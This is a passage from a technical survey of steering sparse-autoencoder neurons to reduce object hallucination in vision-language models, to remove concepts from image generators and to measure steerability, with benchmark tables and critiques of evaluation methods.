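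These edits replaced the activity of whole layers, so they don't show that single neurons store positions. But they suggest testing any neuron that seems to represent an object by moving that object. If the soup was always in the same spot during training, a "soup" neuron and a "left side of the table" neuron would produce the same movement, and an experimenter could tell them apart only by moving the soup. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) makes a related distinction between SAE neurons that respond to general phases of movement, such as grasping, and those that respond only to particular episodes, objects or parts of a path.

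## Reducing false descriptions of images

Clamping a pencil neuron can make LLaVA mention a pencil that isn't in the picture. Even without steering, vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in an image, an error called object hallucination. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that models mostly invent common objects, or objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. Several teams have tried to reduce these errors by steering SAE neurons.

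### POPE and CHAIR

Li and colleagues introduced POPE, a test made of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each of 500 photographs gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The test's three sets of questions differ in how the researchers chose the absent objects: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the photograph.

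The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On POPE, a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. One early model, MultiModal-GPT, always answered "yes" on two of the three sets. An F1 of 0.67 can therefore mean that the model ignores the picture.

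CHAIR scores free descriptions instead. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced it, and it works by comparing the objects named in a caption with human annotations of the image. It has two versions:

CHAIR_I = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

The usual test photographs come from COCO, a dataset with 80 object categories, according to *Two Causes, Not One* (2025). Lamps are not one of those categories, so a caption can mention a lamp that isn't in the photograph without affecting either score.

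### How a model can improve by saying less

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a couch, a book and a cup. The table shows scores for two captions of it. The first mentions a remote control that isn't in the photograph.

| Caption | CHAIR_I | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog on a couch with a book, a cup and a remote" | 20% | 100% | 0.89 |
| "A dog" | 0% | 25% | 0.40 |

The second caption has a perfect CHAIR score but leaves out most of the picture. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting F1 beside CHAIR for this reason.

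Li and colleagues saw the effect of length without changing any neurons. When they asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption", it wrote 64 words on average, and 32.7% of its captions mentioned an absent object. When they asked for "a brief description", it wrote 91 words on average, the share of captions mentioning an absent object rose to 62.7%, and CHAIR_I rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

### Finding the neurons

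Two methods, SSL and SAVE, look for SAE neurons whose activity differs between true and false statements about an image. Both use SAEs trained on the residual stream of the language model, not on the image encoder. They score each neuron j by how often it is active:

sⱼ = (share of true cases where j is active) − (share of false cases where j is active)

A neuron that is active in 70% of true cases and 20% of false ones scores 0.5. The neuron with the highest score is linked to accuracy, and the one with the lowest is linked to hallucination.

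What counts as a case differs between the methods. For SSL, Hua, He and colleagues (*Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, 2025) had LLaVA-NeXT-8B describe 4,000 photographs and recorded its activity as it wrote the name of each object. They kept equal numbers of real and invented objects, 1,784 in all, and set a tenth aside for testing. On that tenth, a simple classifier told real objects from invented ones 69.5% of the time using the "faithful" neuron and 66.7% of the time using the "hallucination" neuron. With randomly chosen neurons, it did no better than guessing.

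In *SAVE*, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked a model 10,000 yes-or-no questions about whether objects were in an image. Half the objects were present, and half were absent but had been suggested by GPT-3.5 as likely to appear in the scene. They then compared the model's activity on right and wrong answers. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the neuron that best distinguished them was more active on the right answer 93% of the time.

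### Applying the change

SSL adds the faithful neuron's output direction at every image position and subtracts the hallucination neuron's direction at every word the model has already written. The size of the change depends on the length of the vector x at that position:

x′ = x ± γ‖x‖ d / ‖d‖

With γ at 0.6, the setting for LLaVA-NeXT, the added vector is 60% as long as x itself. That is a large push.

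Hua and colleagues also applied the two directions, which the SAE had learned from LLaVA-NeXT, to LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. It isn't obvious why this should work, because separately trained models need not represent the same thing with the same direction. Reversing the signs increased hallucination in all three models, which is some evidence that the directions matter. But a random direction may also have opposite effects when added and subtracted, and the researchers did not compare their results with steering along random directions.

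SAVE steers a single neuron only while the model processes its input. In LLaVA-1.6, it adds a fixed multiple of the neuron's output direction. In LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, it clamps the neuron and replaces the layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction. It doesn't add the reconstruction error back, so the results for those two models also include the effect of inserting the SAE.

### Results on captions and questions

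The table gives scores before and after steering. POPE scores are averages over the three sets of questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method and model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL, LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 29.6% → 25.2% | 8.0% → 6.5% | 89.1 → 89.7 |
| SSL, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% → 41.1% | 14.2% → 12.0% | 85.0 → 85.4 |
| SSL, InstructBLIP-7B | 45.4% → 38.5% | 13.1% → 11.5% | 85.4 → 85.2 |
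| SAVE, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.2% → 21.4% | 7.9% → 5.4% | 89.4 → 89.7 |
| SAVE, LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 34.2% → 28.0% | 9.0% → 7.0% | 89.4 → 89.5 |
| SAVE, Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.0% → 20.2% | 7.2% → 5.9% | 88.4 → 89.2 |

Both methods reduced false objects in captions but barely changed the answers to direct questions. SAVE has the better control experiment. In LLaVA-1.6, steering random neurons left CHAIR_S at 31.0%, while strengthening the neuron linked to wrong answers raised it to 38.0%.

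On POPE, SAVE changed many of LLaVA-NeXT's answers but had little effect on its accuracy. It corrected an average of 78 wrong answers per set of 3,000 questions, 37 from "yes" to "no" and 41 from "no" to "yes", so steering didn't simply make the model more inclined to say "no". But average accuracy rose by only 0.12 points, or about 4 questions. If both figures come from the same setup, steering must also have turned about 74 right answers into wrong ones.

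### Did the captions get shorter?

Neither paper reports how many of the objects in a picture the steered captions still mention. Hua and colleagues do report length, and at their chosen settings it hardly fell. Their tests of stronger steering show why length alone isn't enough, as in these results for InstructBLIP:

| Strength γ | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4% | 13.1% | 92 |
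| 0.2 (chosen) | 38.5% | 11.5% | 103 |
| 0.4 | 10.2% | 7.9% | 64 |
| 0.6 | 0.8% | 22.0% | 350 |

At the highest strength, fewer than 1% of captions mention an absent object, but 22% of all the objects mentioned are absent. In a run of 500 captions, about four contained a false object. If each of those contained just one, all 500 captions together named only about 17 objects, even though they were almost four times their normal length. The model was writing long captions that described almost nothing, which only a measure of recall would show directly. Hua and colleagues recognise that such strong steering disrupts the model.

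For SAVE, the two CHAIR scores allow a rough estimate of how many objects each caption mentions. If false mentions occur at random, a caption with n objects includes at least one false one with probability

CHAIR_S = 1 − (1 − CHAIR_I)ⁿ

Solving for n gives about 4.5 objects per caption in LLaVA-1.6 before steering and 4.3 after, so its improvement probably doesn't come from mentioning fewer objects. In Qwen2-VL, the estimate falls from 6.8 to 3.7, so its gain, the largest in the results table, may come mostly from mentioning fewer objects. The estimate could instead have fallen because false mentions became concentrated in fewer captions. Counting the objects in the captions would show which explanation is right.

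In a speed test on LLaVA-NeXT in the supplement to *SAVE* (2026), steering cut the average output from 215 tokens to 174. A rival method that adjusts attention, labeled Devils, cut it to 60. Devils also had the lowest CHAIR_S of any method on that model, at 21.4%.

### The cost on general benchmarks

Hua and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate answers to 60 varied questions for accuracy and detail, each on a scale of 1 to 10. With SSL, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy score rose slightly, from 6.29 to 6.37, but its detail score fell from 6.03 to 5.27. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy score fell from 5.33 to 4.72. InstructBLIP improved a little on both measures.

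SAVE raised the total score on MM-Vet, a test of several visual skills, from 42.2 to 43.7 in LLaVA-1.6. Scores for reading text and judging spatial relations rose, but those for knowledge fell from 33.6 to 30.5 and those for language generation from 36.0 to 32.1. Accuracy on A-OKVQA, which requires common sense about a scene, rose from 66.9% to 70.0%.

However, these scores come from different settings than the caption results. The researchers steered layer 24 at a strength of 15 for CHAIR, but layer 20 at a strength of 3 for MM-Vet and 5 for A-OKVQA. The setting that improved A-OKVQA gave a CHAIR_S of 31.6%, slightly worse than without steering. It is unknown how the setting that improved captions affects general performance.

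The best neuron also depends on the kind of question. In another test, the researchers selected neurons using questions about counting, position and colour as well as the presence of objects. These neurons improved scores for counting and position, which the original neuron had not changed. Each gain was only 5 points on a 200-point scale, or about one more correct answer.

### Choosing neurons for each question

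Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronEye*, select SAE neurons separately for each question and apply them only to the relevant parts of the image. Their aim is to improve answers to visual questions in general, and they do not report POPE or CHAIR scores. The method has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the image-patch vectors at layer 8 of the model.
2. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, label each neuron from the image regions that activate it most. Then sort the neurons into 64 groups with similar labels.
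3. Pass the question to a small trained network, called a router, which picks five groups.
4. For each group, add up its neurons' activations at every patch and select the 60 patches with the highest totals.
5. Adjust the group's activations according to the question, decode them and add the result to the selected patches.

For the question "Are all the players wearing black shirts?", the router might pick a clothing group with two neurons. If their activations are 2 and 1 on a patch of shirt and 0 and 0.5 on a patch of grass, the totals are 3 and 0.5. The shirt patch is then much more likely to be among the 60 patches that change.

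A further step at layer 20 weakens the two directions along which the patch vectors vary most, so that strong concepts don't obscure weaker ones.

The vision-language model and the SAE stay fixed, but the added parts have 107 million trainable parameters. Yan and colleagues trained them on 5,000 questions with known answers. The method can therefore improve a score by fitting the task, as learned multipliers can, and it has far more parameters than they do.

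### Gains and comparison with fixed neurons

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first five columns are from CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial judgment, and the last two are from broader tests.

| Method | Overall | Count | Depth | Distance | Relation | RealWorldQA | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 78.5 | 67.1 | 87.2 | 76.2 | 87.2 | 68.5 | 58.8 |
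| SSL | 77.6 | 66.2 | 84.5 | 76.0 | 87.9 | 69.5 | 58.1 |
| SAVE | 77.9 | 66.2 | 85.7 | 76.5 | 87.2 | 69.0 | 59.2 |
| NeuronEye | 81.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.7 | 89.5 | 68.8 | 59.3 |

Most of NeuronEye's gain comes from questions about distance. The fixed methods, SSL and SAVE, lost a little accuracy on CV-Bench overall, but both beat NeuronEye on RealWorldQA. The comparison favours NeuronEye on spatial questions, because the other two use neurons selected to reduce hallucination and train no new parts on question answering.

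Yan and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method. The last column gives accuracy on questions from the BLINK benchmark that require comparing two views of a scene.

| Version | CV-Bench | Distance | Multi-view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 78.5 | 76.2 | 55.6 |
| Added parts trained without SAE neurons | 76.5 | 69.8 | 55.6 |
| Ordinary vectors instead of SAE neurons, with layer-20 step | 79.4 | 79.5 | 55.6 |
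| Neurons grouped at random, no layer-20 step | 78.6 | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| Layer-20 step only | 78.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 |
| Neurons grouped by concept, no layer-20 step | 80.9 | 84.0 | 55.6 |
| Full method | 81.6 | 85.7 | 63.9 |

Grouping neurons by concept accounts for most of the improvement on CV-Bench, since random groups gave almost none. A version without SAE neurons still gained about 0.9 of the 3.1 points. Only the full method improved the multi-view score. All the other versions scored 55.6, which may mean that they gave nearly the same answer to every question.

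None of these versions isolates the effect of choosing groups separately for each question. A control could use the same five concept groups for every question, or give each question the groups that the router selected for another. Without such a control, the gain could come from strengthening a few generally useful groups.

### Side effects of choosing per question

On Qwen2.5-VL, NeuronEye reduced accuracy less than the fixed methods did. Its largest loss in the comparison was 0.2 points, on depth, where SSL lost 2.7 and SAVE lost 1.5. This result did not hold on LLaVA-1.6-7B, where NeuronEye raised accuracy on spatial relations by 12.1 points but lowered it by 8.3 points on counting and 3.3 on depth.

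It also reduced Qwen's accuracy on medical images from 65.3% to 63.1%, with losses in all five question categories. Yan and colleagues suggest that the SAE, which they trained on everyday photographs, lacks neurons for medical concepts. The router may add to the problem because it always picks five groups, even if none fits. It gives poorly matching groups a lower weight, but a later normalisation step rescales the combined result before it is added to the patches, so low weights for all five groups would do little to shrink the change. A router that could select no groups might avoid some of these losses.

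## Removing or adding concepts in image generators

Developers of text-to-image generators may want to stop them from producing nudity, an artist's style or a copy of a training image. Several teams have tried to do this by suppressing neurons during generation. Others have used the same kind of edit to add a concept.

### From noise to picture

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion, an open family of diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it gradually. A text encoder, often CLIP's, first converts the prompt into vectors c. At each step t, a denoising network takes the current image xₜ and the prompt vectors and predicts the noise in the image. The generator then subtracts a fraction of that prediction. Leaving out some rescaling, a step is

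xₜ₋₁ = xₜ − fraction × noise(xₜ, c, t)

A standard model repeats this for 20 to 100 steps, while a "turbo" model needs only one to four.

The denoising network is usually a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image to a coarse grid, and its second half expands it again. Cross-attention blocks in both halves add information from the prompt to each position of the grid.

An experimenter can change neurons in the text encoder, which alters the instructions for the whole picture, or in the denoising network, which allows a different edit at each step and position. (The UnCLIP experiments described earlier instead changed the image encoding that guides the generator.)

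### How SAeUron suppresses a concept

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) steered SAE neurons in the denoising network. To decide where to intervene, they disabled the cross-attention blocks one at a time. Disabling one block damaged objects the most, and disabling another almost completely removed the artistic style. They trained one SAE on each of these two blocks, using activity from every denoising step. Each SAE has 20,480 neurons, with an average of 32 active at each of the 256 grid positions, and accounts for about 80% of the variance.

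To find the neurons for a concept, they compare each neuron's average activation μᵢ on images with and without it:

scoreᵢ = μᵢ(with) / Σⱼ μⱼ(with) − μᵢ(without) / Σⱼ μⱼ(without)

Suppose the neurons' average activations add up to 40 on cat images and also on all other images. An "ear" neuron that averages 4 on cats and 0.4 on everything else scores 4/40 − 0.4/40 = 0.09. A "fur" neuron that averages 6 on cats and 5.6 on everything else scores only 6/40 − 5.6/40 = 0.01, even though it is more active on cats than the "ear" neuron is. Cywiński and Deja repeat the calculation for every denoising step, because different neurons can matter at early and late steps.

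While the generator runs, SAeUron changes a selected neuron only at positions where its activation z is above the neuron's usual average. The new activation is

z′ = γ × μ(with) × z

where γ is a negative multiplier. If z is 3, μ(with) is 0.5 and γ is −20, the new activation is −30. The edit therefore moves the layer's output by 33 times the neuron's output direction, whereas ablation would move it by only 3.

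Removing objects required these large negative multipliers. In a test on cats, dogs and towers, setting γ to 0, which is ordinary ablation, removed the object from at most 8.7% of images, even with 30 neurons selected. The best negative multiplier removed it from 97.0%. Ablation presumably did so little because the other neurons and the part of the activity that the SAE misses still contain enough information to draw the object. Styles were much easier to remove, and one neuron with a γ of −1 worked for all of them. For objects, the researchers had to tune both settings separately, and used between 1 and 30 neurons and multipliers from −5 to −30.

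### Scoring removal, retention and image quality

Cywiński and Deja tested the method on *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark that asks a generator for pictures of 20 objects in 50 styles. Image classifiers then name the object and the style in each picture. The style classifier is 98% accurate on images from the unedited generator, so few of the errors after an edit come from the classifier itself. The evaluation uses four scores:

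- Unlearning accuracy is the share of images requested with the removed concept in which the classifier doesn't recognise it.
- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of correct classifications for other concepts of the same kind, such as dogs after the removal of cats.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the same share for the other kind of concept, such as styles after the removal of cats.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a reference set. Lower is better.

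Retention and realism need separate scores because a picture can pass one test and fail the other. The table lists four possible results after someone removes the concept "cat" from an image generator.

| Prompt | Picture | Classifier's verdict | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat on a sofa | A sharp picture of an empty sofa | Cat removed | Good |
| A cat on a sofa | A grey smear | Cat removed | Poor |
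| A dog | A lifelike horse | Dog lost | Good |
| A dog | A smeared but recognisable dog | Dog kept | Poor |

The next table compares SAeUron with four methods that change the generator's weights. All columns except FID are percentages.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 62.2 |
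| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 65.6 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 182.0 |
| CA | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 54.2 |

CA has the best FID but removed fewer than half of the objects. ESD's FID is close to SAeUron's, but after ESD removed one object, the classifier recognised only 55.8% of the others, a loss that would not be visible from FID alone.

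SAeUron was the best overall at removing styles, and it could remove many at once. When Cywiński and Deja suppressed 49 of the 50 styles together, the generator still produced the remaining one correctly 96.7% of the time. SalUn did better than SAeUron at removing objects on all three scores.

### Damage to similar concepts

The average for retained objects hides severe damage to a few of them. After SAeUron removed cats, the classifier recognised none of the dogs and only 3.0% of the rabbits. The average over the 19 remaining objects was still 87.5%, because most of them have little in common with a cat. After SAeUron removed rabbits, the classifier recognised none of the cats and only 12.6% of the fishes.

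Cywiński and Deja traced the problem with cats and dogs to a neuron that responds to the heads of both animals. Their score selects this neuron for both concepts during the first ten denoising steps, when the picture is still mostly noise. In later steps, the selected neurons distinguish the two animals much better. Inspecting what a neuron responds to helped the researchers explain the failure but did not prevent it.

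Removal also varied between objects. The classifier still recognised humans in 91.4% of the images that should have had none, and statues in 73.0%.

On a different benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, SAeUron cut the number of exposed body parts that a nudity detector found from 743 to 18. It did far worse on broad categories such as hate, harassment and violence. The overall share of images that another detector classified as inappropriate fell only from 46.9% to 44.6%. Cywiński and Deja suggest that an SAE trained on the denoising network learns visual parts, such as ears and whiskers, and that an abstract idea like harassment has no such parts.

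### Artefacts in the edited images

The classifiers can't distinguish an empty sofa from a grey smear, and FID can also miss the smears if it is calculated over a set that includes many images the edit barely changed. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, examined only images from which a method was supposed to remove something. They used a vision-language model to check each one for visible defects, such as a grey blob or a large area of uniform colour. It found defects in 57% of SAeUron's images, compared with 2% of images from the unedited generator.

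The researchers attribute the defects to the size of the edit. With a typical multiplier, 27.6% of the values in the edited activity lay outside the range the generator normally produces, so the later layers had not been trained to handle them.

A missing error term may also contribute. Cassano and colleagues describe SAeUron as replacing the layer's activity with the SAE's edited reconstruction. Cywiński and Deja's published pseudocode does add a correction at the end, but the printed term has one entry for each of the 20,480 SAE neurons, so it can't be added to the layer's much shorter vector. It is probably a misprint for the reconstruction error.

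The vision-language model seems to miss defects that people notice. Cassano and colleagues had 18 people rate 150 images, including some from *SAEmnesia* (2025), a related method that uses labelled examples to tie each concept to one SAE neuron. People saw defects in 90.7% of the SAEmnesia images, while the model flagged 39.5%.

Cassano and colleagues propose using SAE neurons only to find the concept. Their method marks the grid positions where a concept's neurons are unusually active, and the positions next to them. It then overwrites the activity at the marked positions with activity copied from random unmarked positions in the same picture, so the generator itself produced every copied vector. The table shows the results for objects.

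| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Images with defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron's neurons, with copied patches | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia's neurons, with copied patches | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 15.5% |

Copying patches greatly reduced the defects but made concept removal slightly less effective. People chose the copied-patch version over SAEmnesia's in 885 of the 927 judgments where they stated a preference, though they rated both images as bad in another 231.

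The final published version of SAeUron reports less removal (78.8%) than this table does, but much better retention (95.5% and 95.6%). The published scores average 90.0%, higher than the 84.4% for the version with copied patches. Cassano and colleagues may have used results from an earlier version or with other multipliers. If the published version used gentler multipliers, its image defect rate may also be below 57%. *SAEmnesia* claims a gain of 9.22% over the earlier SAE method, which matches the gap between its average and that of the weaker SAeUron figures in this table. Against the published figures, the gain would be about 1.6 points.

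### Different blocks for layout, detail and style

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied SDXL Turbo, which can generate an image in a single step. They trained SAEs on the changes that four cross-attention blocks make to the residual stream. To steer the model, they added a multiple of a neuron's output direction at positions the user chose. This method preserves the part of the original signal that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

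Judging by how the pictures looked after neurons were added, an early block seems to set the overall composition, a late block to add details to objects, and the block after that to fill in colour, texture and style. The role of the middle block remained unclear.

Surkov and colleagues then built a benchmark to measure such edits. For each example, they generated two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They found the neurons whose activity differed most between the two animals, then generated the bunny again while subtracting some of the bunny's neurons and adding some of the pig's. They used CLIP to measure how well the result matched the "pig" prompt, and LPIPS, a perceptual distance, to measure how much it differed from the original picture. To compare methods at the same amount of overall change, they varied the number of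 neurons and the strength of the edit.

In eight of the nine types of edit, steering SAE neurons produced images that fit the new prompt better than steering native neurons did, for the same amount of change. It also worked better than a simple method that transfers the block's whole activity, although that method was highly effective too. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture.

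The researchers also counted how many of the selected neurons came from each block. Most of the neurons for adding or changing objects came from the detail block, and most of those for colour, material, background and style came from the style block. These counts are only indirect evidence that the blocks have different roles, because they show where the two pictures' activity differed, not how much each block changed the result. Few neurons came from the composition block, even though its neurons had strong effects when the researchers added them by hand. This may be because the paired pictures shared the same noise and most of the prompt, so their compositions hardly differed.

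The SAEs also worked on the ordinary, multi-step version of SDXL without further training, but the edit needed an adjustment. At each step, that model runs its denoising network once with the prompt (giving output p) and once without it (giving u), then combines the outputs as u + g(p − u), where g is greater than 1. If an edit shifts both outputs by δ, p − u stays the same, so the combined output shifts only by δ. Surkov and colleagues therefore add the neuron's direction in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the run without. If this shifts p by δ and u by −δ, the combined output shifts by (2g − 1)δ, which is 9δ when g is 5.

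### Newer generators

Steering was again weak at deletion in 2026, when Cassano and colleagues used an SDXL Turbo SAE from Surkov and colleagues to remove objects. The classifier failed to recognise the target in 13.9% of images, but it also failed on 14.4% of the objects that nobody had tried to remove, so there is no sign that steering removed anything. Steering also caused visible defects in 61% of the images.

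Copying patches cut the defects to 8% but left removal at 14.4%, so most of the objects remained in the pictures. A combined score that averages removal, retention and freedom from defects still rose from 46.2 to 64.2.

There is less evidence on more recent designs. Surkov and colleagues trained an SAE on FLUX Schnell, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. They showed a few pictures in which adding a neuron had a recognisable effect, but reported no benchmark scores. The division into composition, detail and style blocks may not apply to transformers, since it follows the U-Net's path from a coarse grid back to a fine one.

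### Steering the text encoder

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, change the prompt's vectors before denoising begins. They train an SAE on the text encoder, pass the name of a concept C through it and add the result to the prompt's vectors x:

x′ = x + W_dec (λ × ENC(x_C))

ENC computes the SAE neurons' activations for the concept's name, W_dec holds their output directions, and λ sets the strength. A negative λ removes the concept. The edit uses every SAE neuron that the name activates, in proportion to its activation, so no one has to choose individual neurons. For a given concept and strength, the edit adds a fixed vector, as a difference in means does.

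The method is simpler than SAeUron, and one trained SAE can serve several generators. But it has no equivalent of SAeUron's activation threshold, so it subtracts the same vector from a prompt about a mountain as from a prompt for nudity. This could worsen images from ordinary prompts if the vector overlaps with other concepts. The method also can't restrict the edit to one region of the image.

Acting on text could work better for abstract concepts, because a text encoder can represent "violence" without breaking it into visual parts. In the published examples, removing violence made blood disappear from the pictures. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because blood is a visual element, and Cywiński and Deja say that SAeUron can also remove blood.

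### Whether a memorised image sits in a few neurons

All these methods assume that what they remove depends on a small set of units. Researchers can test this assumption more strictly with memorised training images, because they know exactly which picture should disappear. Given certain prompts, a diffusion model reproduces a training image almost exactly (verbatim memorisation) or copies its layout while varying some details (template memorisation).

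In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for each memorised prompt and deactivated them. For verbatim copies, deactivating a few neurons was often enough, and finding them took 14.2 seconds on average. Template copies usually required deactivating more neurons, but the method worked for most of them too. For some prompts, it failed even after deactivating a substantial number of neurons. The researchers concluded that memorisation in these cases is spread over many neurons in several layers.

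A second 2024 study, *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, makes the stronger claim that memorisation lies in a compact part of the network that different images share. The researchers used different subsets of memorised prompts to choose which neurons to prune. Each subset produced a model that copied much less, and the chosen neurons overlapped substantially. Attempts to extract training images from the pruned models also failed.

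*Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes both studies' assumption that memorisation is local. It reports that pruning fails to remove memorised images unless it also damages the generator's general quality, and it gives three further results:

- The inputs that trigger a memorised image are spread widely through the space of text vectors, so the original caption is only one of many.
- Different text vectors that produce the same image can cause very different activity inside the network.
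- Different pruning methods select different weights for the same image.

Suppose caption A produces a memorised photograph through neuron 1, and a text vector B that looks unrelated produces the same photograph through neuron 2. Deactivating neuron 1 stops caption A from producing the photograph, but vector B still produces it. An experimenter who tests only caption A would wrongly conclude that the model can no longer produce it.

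On this account, most of the two sides' observations are compatible. A few neurons can be necessary for copying an image from one caption even if the model also stores that image elsewhere. The overlap in the 2024 study came from applying one pruning method to different prompts, while the disagreement in *Finding DoRI* came from applying different methods to the same image. A method that always tends to select a certain kind of neuron would produce both results. The later experiments are a better test of whether an image has been removed, because they include searches for other ways to make the model produce it.

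*Finding DoRI* proposes adversarial fine-tuning as a remedy, which trains the model against triggers like these and doesn't rely on the memory having one location. This is more robust than pruning, but unlike steering, it changes the weights.

Searching for other inputs is also a useful test of concept removal. A concept may be even harder to locate than an image, since *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) describes concepts as spread over many prompts and parameters rather than tied to one training example. Cassano and colleagues report that an attack on SAeUron reduced the removal score for objects from 83.7% to 34.2% by adjusting five extra tokens at the start of the prompt over 40 attempts.

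Cywiński and Deja found a similar fall but argue that the objects did not come back. The attack counts as successful if the classifier names the removed object on any attempt, and the classifier's answers are largely random when the picture contains no object. If it picked among 20 objects independently and with equal probability, it would name the right one at least once in 40 attempts about 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The CLIP similarity between the pictures and the object's name rose only from 0.233 before the attack to 0.240 after a successful one.

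The nudity results support this explanation. The same attack succeeded on only two of 143 prompts (1.4%) when measured with a nudity detector, which can return no detections and doesn't have to pick one of 20 objects.

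## Comparing scores for control and for preserved quality

Researchers have scored steering by counting changed labels, measuring a gripper's path and having a language model grade sentences. The table lists the main scores from experiments on CLIP, vision-language models, robots and image generators.

| Experiment | What counts as success | Does it check the intended concept? | Side effects measured |
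|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | Label probabilities change a lot | No | None |
| Suresh and colleagues | CLIP's top label matches the neuron's label on all 32 images | Yes | None |
| Pach and colleagues, one-word answers | The answer resembles the neuron's top images | Yes, through example images | None |
| Pach and colleagues, judged answers | The concept appears or disappears | Yes | Prompt not followed, or unrelated content lost |
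| Kulkarni and colleagues | The answer resembles the neuron's label | Yes, if the label is right | None |
| Kravets and colleagues | The description loses or swaps an object | Yes | New false details |
| Qin and colleagues | The answer moves towards a new label | Yes | Abnormally long answers |
| Wang and colleagues (HONES) | The task score rises | Only the task | None |
| Häon and colleagues | The arm's height or speed changes | Yes | None |
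| Babu and colleagues | The arm's height or speed rises | Yes | Failed tasks |
| Hua and colleagues; Park and colleagues | Captions mention fewer absent objects | Yes | Caption length or general benchmarks, some at other strengths |
| Yan and colleagues | More answers are correct | Only the task | Losses on other kinds of question |
| Cywiński and Deja | A classifier no longer recognises the concept | Yes | Other concepts lost, poorer images |
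| Surkov and colleagues | The picture fits a new prompt | Yes | Total change to the picture |

Six of the 14 rows include no measure of side effects. Papers also define "steerability" in several ways. Joseph and colleagues define it as a sum of squared changes in probability, while Kulkarni and colleagues define it as the similarity between two pieces of text. A value of 0.2 would pass the threshold under the first definition but fall below the average SAE neuron's score under the second, so readers can't rank methods by comparing these numbers across papers.

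### The slope of behaviour against strength

Research on text-only language models offers two widely used scores. The first comes from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers added difference-in-means vectors to two chat models and used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about traits or attitudes. Each question had one answer that showed the target trait and one that did not. They measured the model's preference, m, as the target answer's unnormalised score (logit) minus the other answer's.

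The researchers calculated the average preference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. They define steerability as the slope of that line:

s = Σ(λ − λ̄)(m − m̄) / Σ(λ − λ̄)²

Here λ is the steering strength, and λ̄ and m̄ are averages. With only three strengths, −1, 0 and 1, the formula reduces to half the difference between the last and first values of m:

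| Pattern | m at −1 | m at 0 | m at 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Levels off | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Responds late | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

All three patterns have the same slope, although positive steering has no effect in the second and negative steering has no effect in the third. The unsteered value doesn't affect the slope because zero is the midpoint of the steering strengths, as it is for the seven strengths that Tan and colleagues used. Steering "low" neurons moved Häon and colleagues' robot arm lower, but steering "high" neurons didn't move it higher, and the slope would also be positive in that case.

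The slope can be positive even if no answer changes. For example, if steering raises m from −6 to −2, the unwanted answer still scores much higher than the wanted one.

Averaging over questions also hides the ones that steering moves the wrong way. If steering has a slope of 3 on two questions and −1 on two others, the average is 1, the same as if all four had a slope of 1. Tan and colleagues found several sets in which almost half of the questions moved the wrong way. Some of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers had balanced the training questions so that the target answer was equally often A or B, but the vectors often steered the model more easily towards one letter, and the favoured letter differed between sets.

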